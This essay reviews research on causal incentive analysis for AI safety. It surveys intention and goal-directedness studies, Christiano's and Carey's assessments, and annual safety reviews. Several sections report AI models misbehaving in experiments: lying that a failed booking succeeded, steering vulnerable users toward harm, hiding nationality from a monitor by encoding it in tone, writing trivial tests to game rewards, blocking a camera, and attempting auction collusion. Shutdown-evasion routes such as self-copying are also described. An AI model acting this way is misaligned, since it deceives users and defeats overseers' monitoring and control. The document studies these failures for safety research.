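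Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. But he would still have started the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. Ward and colleagues prove that a graph admits an intention to cause an outcome exactly when it admits an instrumental control incentive, which requires a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility.

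They then looked for intentions in GPT-4 by changing its prompts. They told it to make a user say "banana" once, and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. This behaviour fits a diagram of the task, in which the user saying "banana" is on a path to the utility and the user saying "apple" is not, though anyone who had read the instruction would have expected the same behaviour.

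Such evidence is hard to interpret, as another example shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Because the examples are individual exchanges with a finished model, they can't show whether a different training objective would have removed the intention.

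### Do language models do their best?

The theory assumes that the agent is optimal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested a weaker version of this assumption, which is that a model makes full use of the abilities it has. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score given the model's abilities − random score).

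A value of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did not solve the task perfectly. A value of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks involved stacking three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers estimated a model's abilities by giving it parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities should do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

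Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Although this study did not use a graph to make predictions, its result matters for predictions made that way. A second measurement has value of information because it would help the model choose taller blocks, so an optimal agent with no other goal would take it. A developer who relied on that incentive to predict behavior would have overestimated how much information these models gather. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models competing goals, such as finishing quickly or keeping answers short. The models also date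 from spring 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined what an agent's goal-directed behaviour depends on. The agent coped well when the researchers altered a task without making it harder, and when it had to reach intermediate goals first. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected its behaviour, and a diagram of the intended task would leave those cues out.

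*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that whether reinforcement learning moves a model towards the optimal policy depends on how often the model already tries the rewarded behaviour. The researchers studied when models give up a familiar action after it fails, in a setting where the optimal policy was known. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as their training data suggested. Reinforcement learning made them switch more where switching helped and less where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, despite its benefits. An incentive can therefore be present in a diagram, and strong, without affecting a model that almost never tries the rewarded behaviour.

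### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that such incentives can matter. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Over several rounds, they collected its conversations with simulated users and trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

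In one environment, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another environment, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user tries it, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users chose the harmful action.

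A diagram of the second case has a directed path from the model's advice, through the user's action, to the later ratings, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the action. The trained model behaved accordingly. Williams and colleagues cite work by Everitt and others for the general point that systems trained to maximise a reward have an incentive to influence its source. Their experiments were not designed to test a graphical criterion, so the agreement is less likely to come from choosing convenient examples. But the graph would have admitted the same incentive even if training had not produced manipulation, so the result could not have refuted the criterion.

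The researchers also ran therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these users were only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same graph describes both groups, because they differ only in how they respond to the model. An analyst could have used the graph to identify the danger, but not to predict which users would be harmed.

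Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Both remedies kept user ratings as the source of reward, so the model could still earn reward by manipulating users in ways that the filter missed.

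All these users were simulated, and language models produced their ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that the environment in which harmful actions lead to good experiences is unrealistic. They argue that their results are still relevant if even a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.

### Hidden nationality in loan decisions

*MONA* comes closest to a controlled test on language models. It uses causal influence diagrams to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with the short-sighted method it introduces. Its experiments train agents both ways with the same rewards, so the only difference is whether an early action gets credit for the rewards of later ones.

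In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviews invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, a sensitive attribute, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the first step. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while whether income exceeds expenses predicts it only 70 per cent of the time.

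The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide information about nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, the applicant was a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary described her finances more negatively. The model trained with the new method scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

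The researchers changed only the nationality in each application to find out whether nationality caused the decisions. This is close to a direct check of counterfactual fairness. They also tried a version of the new method in which approval for the summary depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from it. This restored a path from the summary, through the later decision, to the first step's reward.

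| Training method | Is the summary rewarded for its effect on the decision? | Does nationality affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| New method, approval independent of the decision | No | No |
| New method, approval based on the fixed copy's decision | Yes | Yes |

The behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed the path and returned when they restored it. The experiment connects the two fields more directly than the theoretical papers do. The model discriminated by nationality because its first step benefited from influencing its second, so removing this control incentive also removed the discrimination. *MONA* presents the task as an example of reasoning hidden from a monitor and does not analyse it as a fairness problem.

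A positive prediction failed in one run, when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still didn't mention nationality and continued to hide it in the summary. The researchers think this happened because the model rarely mentioned nationality to begin with, so training had little to reinforce. This fits the later finding about actions that a model seldom tries.

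Another experiment had the model write tests for a program and then the program itself, with ten runs of each training method. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. It earned a high reward in training but did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With the new method, the model earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they think this affected what it learned.

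In a third experiment, an agent in a grid world could collect a reward twice by blocking a camera. It did this only when it optimised far enough ahead. The main version calculated the best policy directly, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test how systems learn.

The researchers built all three environments to allow the kind of cheating their method should prevent. *MONA* also acknowledges that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent might stumble on a harmful strategy that looks good in the short term.

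### An auction without collusion

An appendix to *MONA* describes an experiment closer to mechanism design, in which the expected behaviour did not appear. Two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each agent had a maximum price for every auction and, if it won, earned the difference between that price and what it paid. Each had the higher maximum in exactly half the auctions.

The researchers expected that agents trained one auction at a time would gradually bid up to their limits, and they did. They expected agents trained on the whole series to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. These agents experimented with collusion by telling each other their limits, dropping hints or encoding the limits in their opening bids. Their rewards rose when they did so, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits.

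This shows that agents can fail to adopt a behaviour even after trying it and earning more from it, though it doesn't contradict the theory. The researchers attribute this failure to the learning setup, which had longer episodes than the other language-model experiments and two agents learning at once. They left the experiment out of their main results because it was inconclusive.

### What a decisive test would look like

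The most informative test would compare two training setups that differ only in one arrow of the causal diagram, with the same models, data and amount of training. Researchers would predict the behaviour in each setup beforehand. The incentive would have to be strong in the setup with the arrow, and the model would have to show the incentivised behaviour occasionally before training. Otherwise, good behaviour in both setups would not be evidence about the arrow's effect.

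The simulated users in the work by Williams and colleagues would suit such a test. In one setup, as in the original experiment, a user who took the harmful action would then give higher ratings. In the other, the ratings would come from a copy of the user who had received neutral advice, so the action the model had influenced could not affect the ratings. The second setup uses a path-specific objective, which is practical here because researchers can run a simulated user twice. The prediction is that training would make the model push users towards the harmful action only in the first setup.

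In a third setup, researchers could remove an arrow that is irrelevant according to the graph, such as one leading to a record that never affects the ratings. If manipulation fell there too, something other than the incentive would be responsible. Researchers could also repeat the comparison with stronger models to see whether the prediction becomes more accurate as systems get closer to optimal.

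Sahbane and colleagues ran the basic comparison in a game simple enough to solve by hand. *MONA* ran a similar comparison with language models. Its two diagrams differ in which rewards count towards an action, and each of its language-model tasks has only two steps. Carey's thesis, the fullest recent account of the theory, reports no experiments on AI systems.

A convincing test would also need a case where the diagram and an experienced engineer's judgement disagree. Many engineers could have predicted the loan result without a diagram, because training that gives a model no credit for its later decisions doesn't reward it for hiding information that those decisions could use. Of the experiments on learning systems, only Langlois and Everitt's compared the diagrams with a rival explanation that made a different prediction, and its environments had only a few states.

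## How have safety researchers judged the payoff?

Because there are few experiments, safety researchers have mostly judged causal incentive analysis by argument, and they have had different benefits in mind. A developer might want assurance that a system is safe, such as a proof that a recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions. Researchers might want ideas for better designs, or clearer concepts for discussing what can go wrong. Engineers might reason better about a training objective after drawing a diagram of it. A framework too weak to certify a system could still be worth learning for one of these other reasons.

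### Christiano's answer in 2021

Paul Christiano's 2021 answer on the AI Alignment Forum is the most detailed assessment of the work's usefulness from outside the group. A reader had asked him how several theoretical lines of research compared with the ones he favoured. He warned that his views were half-baked and that he didn't know some of the research well.

He was most positive about the analysis as an aid to engineers' reasoning. He thought applying it to deployed reinforcement learning systems was a good idea, and he saw value in researchers in that field thinking through such questions formally. He expected the group's work to make this thinking easier and more likely to reach correct conclusions.

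He doubted that the framework could do much more, and especially that it could provide assurance. He gave three reasons: most useful systems will have problematic control incentives anyway, developers need more detail than the framework offers, and it misses important incentives. Carey answered all three in the comments, and Everitt also answered the third.

Christiano was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents and of what it means to align them, than about causal incentives research. He put agent foundations, the study of basic concepts such as agency and abstraction, between the two. He thought even Kosoy's work was probably less valuable than more directly applicable research, "though not by a huge factor".

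### Useful systems will have troubling incentives anyway

Christiano argued that even an exhaustive framework could not act as a filter, because most systems people want to deploy will eventually have problematic control incentives. For example, an AI system that runs a company's customer service can do its job better by influencing what customers believe, how staff respond to its requests and how much computing power it gets. A diagram of the system would have a directed path through each of these to its utility. Diagrams of almost all rival products would too, so a test that flags such paths wouldn't help the company choose between them.

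Carey strongly agreed that nobody could remove an agent's incentives to control everything, but he defended the narrower aim of protecting particular variables, such as a shutdown button. He thought even a proof that this was impossible would be useful, because it could justify moving resources to learning-based approaches.

Accepting this reply means giving up on certifying whole systems. The customer-service system might have no incentive to interfere with its shutdown button but a strong incentive to mislead customers.

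The narrower aim has also proved hard to meet. In his 2024 thesis, Carey describes several ways a shutdown button can fail. The system might ignore the instruction or influence whether anyone gives it. It might also copy itself beforehand and so keep affecting the world after it shuts down. The guarantee he and Everitt developed rests on obedience, caution and the overseer's vigilance. Carey says researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, particularly a way to give the system a reason to tell its overseer everything the overseer needs to know.

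### The detail that a graph leaves out

Christiano argued that if useful systems will have these incentives, developers need to know how their agents respond to them, or at least exactly what the incentives are. He was less sure that developers who knew this much detail would also need a general framework.

Carey agreed with this too, and said the group had privately discussed more specific quantities, such as whether a particular decision causes a variable to take a particular value. For the recommender, this would mean asking whether inflammatory posts make users angrier, not just whether posts can affect opinions.

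Carey's later work on shutdown led him to a similar view. He found that obedience, caution and vigilance depend on precisely how one variable responds to another. If one agent stops when told to stop and another speeds up, both have an arrow from the instruction to the decision, so the graph doesn't show which agent is obedient.

He therefore advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. His example is the problem of getting an AI system to explain its decisions. Researchers could use the concept of a response incentive to identify which observations and internal weights of the system would change an optimal agent's decision if altered. A full treatment would also have to measure how much each one matters. It would have to establish whether the system can explain itself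 at all, which has little to do with incentives. His advice comes close to conceding Christiano's point, since it makes the framework one tool among several.

Measuring the strength of an incentive is difficult even with unlimited data. The definitions of response, control and impact incentives all compare what happened in a case with what would have happened in the same case under different conditions, and an experiment can observe only one of the two.

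Suppose a tester tells an agent to stop in half of all trials, chosen at random. The agent stops in 50 per cent of the trials with the instruction and 50 per cent of those without it. It may be ignoring the instruction and tossing a coin. Or it may obey in half of all cases and do the opposite in the rest. Both explanations predict the same results, even though the instruction never changes the decision in the first and always changes it in the second.

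A developer might settle this by rerunning the software with the same random numbers, but the same can't be done with a person, so the problem remains for incentives that work through users' opinions. Carey thinks the problem matters little if an analyst only wants to use the graph to rule out incentives. To measure their strength from realistic data, he says, researchers will have to assume that certain variables are independent or find definitions that are easier to test.

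### Incentives that the test misses

Christiano still objected that the existing approach, even with easy improvements, would miss too many important incentives to provide real assurance. In his example, agent A predicts the world, and agent B optimises A's predictions about B's own actions. He wanted to say that the combined system has an incentive to manipulate the world, but could not see an easy way to express this in the formalism.

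Suppose A predicts how each possible announcement would affect a company's share price, and B publishes the one predicted to raise the price most. B's utility is the prediction, which A makes before investors hear anything. No directed path runs from B's announcement through investors' beliefs to B's utility, so by the single-decision test, B has no incentive to influence those beliefs. But B will publish a misleading announcement if A correctly predicts that it would raise the price most.

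Carey treated this as part of a wider problem, in which an agent can have an incentive to influence something that doesn't contribute to its reward. He said the group was starting to study these "side-effect incentives" and had not decided whether they were as dangerous as control incentives. The thesis includes a concept of this kind, the impact incentive, and gives a complete graphical test for it for single decisions.

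A test for impact would flag B, because the announcement affects what investors believe. But nearly every useful action affects something, so the test would also flag many harmless systems. Widening the definition to catch more incentives makes the analysis harder to use as a filter, which was Christiano's other worry.

Everitt's reply, that diagrams with several agents were meant for such cases, fit the example better. The actor-critic system has much the same structure as the example, and later work on mechanised graphs shows when the single-decision test is unreliable for such systems. This can keep an analyst from trusting a false guarantee, but it is not a general test for what several systems have an incentive to do together. Carey has since added graphical criteria for an agent that makes several decisions.

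### Turning the theory into designs

Carey gives the fullest insider assessment in the last chapter of his thesis, where he measures his research against the goals he set for it. He calls its application to the design of safe AI "a partial success at this stage".

Carey's two main examples of work on machine learning systems are the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues and the tests of intention in language models by Ward and colleagues. Neither was fully independent of the group. Carey and Everitt co-wrote the first, and Carey and colleagues listed Francis Rhys Ward as a group member in their 2023 tutorial. Other researchers had proposed using the concepts to measure manipulation or to audit systems for safety. Carey concedes that few people have tried to turn the theory into practical specifications and nobody yet knows how well these attempts will work.

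He thinks one reason is the knowledge required. To stop a recommender from manipulating users, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation, so that training can teach it to ignore that effect, or an account of how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading systems in 2024 did not use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive.

Jon Richens and Everitt proved, also in 2024, that an agent must know the causal structure of its environment if it can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. For example, a recommender that kept choosing well whatever happened to its users, its posts or the layout of the site would have to know how these affect clicks. This result offers some hope because designers might be able to use the agent's knowledge to shape its incentives.

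Carey cautions that real systems cannot adapt to every possible change, so they may lack a full causal model. Even if they have one, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or edit it. Carey also notes that the theorem covers only knowledge of what interventions would do, which isn't enough to calculate a path-specific objective.

He suggests testing whether leading systems contain causal models, as researchers had begun to do for chess and Othello, and studying how to extract them. He adds that a redesigned system may perform worse than the unsafe original. That could deter a company from using the method even if it had all the necessary information.

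*MONA* appeared after this assessment, and its proof and experiments on language models improve the track record of causal incentive analysis. The diagrams clearly helped to explain why its training method should work. It is less clear that the idea for the method came from them, since shortening an agent's planning horizon is a natural remedy for long-term scheming.

### Have the concepts become clearer?

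Carey is more confident on this question. He believes he achieved his goal of introducing tools that make safety problems more precise and organised. His main evidence is again the work by Farquhar and colleagues, who described a range of worries as control incentives on different delicate parts of the environment. For instance, they treated manipulating a user's preferences and tampering with training data as two cases of one problem. They also showed that several existing proposals were forms of path-specific objective.

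Classifying cases is useful if it helps researchers apply a solution from one case to another, or recognize a flaw they have seen before. For example, the idea of a stable variable exposed an assumption that several proposals shared. But classification doesn't show that any of the solutions would work on a capable system.

Carey also lists theoretical research that built on the framework, including work on deception and unfair incentives. He modestly describes his own progress towards a complete test for value of information as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety. A doctoral candidate has good reason to present his contributions favourably, so the limits he admits are probably more informative than his claims of success.

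Causal incentives research has some outside support. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that good alignment theory should work on deep learning as soon as it comes out, and that theory that doesn't is unlikely to be useful later unless it helps to produce something that does. The commenter named causal incentives as one of the main lines of work that had already met this demanding standard "somewhat", along with research by John Wentworth and Richard Ngo.

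The comment gives no example of what the causal incentives work had achieved. It was a reply to someone pessimistic about alignment theory in general, who argued that most theory in machine learning fails and that alignment theorists have no artificial general intelligence to test their ideas on. Experiments on trained language models partly address that complaint, but they can't show whether the concepts will still apply to far more capable systems.

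### Help for working engineers

Christiano's most favourable judgement was that he expected the framework to help reinforcement learning researchers reach correct conclusions. This is also his hardest judgement to check, because he gave no case in which the framework had helped and such a benefit might leave little trace. An engineer who draws a diagram, notices that a reward depends on users' beliefs and changes the reward has no reason to publish a paper about it.

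The people best placed to use the tools in this way include several at Google DeepMind. Everitt, Farquhar and Zachary Kenton, who all helped develop the tools, are core contributors to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's plan for reducing the risks of artificial general intelligence. Alex Turner, who argues that trained systems generally don't aim for reward, is also a core contributor. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced causal incentive analysis, also co-wrote the plan.

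The author list shows that people who understand incentive diagrams have some influence on the company's safety work, but not that the plan depends on the diagrams or that engineers who train the company's models use them.

The habit may not have spread widely, since Vonk and his co-authors reported a reluctance to use such models. A trial could settle whether the effort is worthwhile. Researchers could give engineers descriptions of training setups, some of which reward manipulation, and compare how many faults the engineers find with and without instruction in the diagrams.

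### The annual reviews

Three annual surveys of technical AI safety show how much attention the work received. They index current research more than they judge its quality, but they do estimate staffing and list critiques.

| Edition | Place of the work | Estimated full-time staff | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An entry called "Causal foundations" | 4–8 | Left blank |
| 2024 | An entry on using causal models to understand agents | 1–10 | None found |
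| 2025 | No entry of its own | No estimate | No entry |

In the 2023 edition, Gavin and his fellow compilers described the aim as designing environments in which agents have no incentive to defect. They expected the benefit to come through path-specific objectives, which don't require designers to specify human values in full. In judging this design work, they identified stability as the bottleneck, the same weakness that Farquhar and colleagues identified.

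The staffing estimate was small but not unusual for theory. Gavin estimated that 2 full-time researchers worked on the learning-theoretic agenda and about 80 on working out everything a neural network computes. Carey and colleagues listed 13 members of the working group that July, 11 at universities and 2 at Google DeepMind. If the staffing estimate and the membership list are both right, many members must have worked on this research only part-time.

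By 2024 the expected payoff had moved from better designs to clearer concepts. By then the entry described removing incentives to defect as the group's original purpose, which explained its name, and understanding agents as its current one. The two outputs it listed for 2024 were the theorem about causal models and a way to measure how goal-directed an agent is.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) dropped the entry, though it lists the Causal Incentives Working Group as one of Google DeepMind's safety teams. It places an extended version of *Agent Incentives* under AI control, which studies how to get useful work from a system that may be trying to sabotage that work. It lists the study of goal-directedness in language models under capability evaluations, and a paper on agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs under theory for aligning several AIs. *MONA*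 appears under two other headings.

This might mean that the agenda had split into separate projects. It might equally reflect the new layout, since that year's edition grouped research more by type of solution and less by who led it. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against them. Arb Research did not place the work in its "graveyard" of inactive research.

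The lack of critiques in the earlier editions doesn't show approval either. The compilers missed the objections Christiano had published in 2021 on a forum they knew well. Arb Research says that technical critiques are somewhat rare and that its coverage of them is probably poor. The 2023 edition does list Carey and Everitt as critics of someone else's research agenda, which treats corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) as the opposite of seeking power. Their work on human control had at least given other researchers something to argue with.

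### Did anyone weigh the other applications?

In his answer, Christiano judged the framework by what it could do for reinforcement learning systems and for alignment. He did not mention fairness or mechanism design. The 2023 review lists four outputs from that year, on topics including agents, deception and decision theory. It leaves out the main paper on causal games and the work on unfair utility functions by Jørgensen and colleagues, both also from 2023.

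The 2025 review covers too late a period to include the group's fairness paper or the research on causal mechanism design, but its compilers at Arb Research did not consider either field irrelevant to safety. They list one paper on making language models fairer by altering their internal workings and another on using language models to design mechanisms automatically, though neither is about causal incentives.

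Only Carey gives fairness any weight, and he does so briefly. One of his original goals was to explore how incentive concepts relate to both fairness and safety, so that people could use them in designs or in legal and ethical analysis. He suggested comparing specifications for fair and controllable systems to find general principles of safe design. In his closing assessment, he counts fairness in favour of the concepts' clarity, and counts the paper by Jørgensen and colleagues as theory that others built on the framework. But he names no general principle that came from the comparison. When he turns to practical applications, all his examples concern safety, and he does not mention mechanism design.
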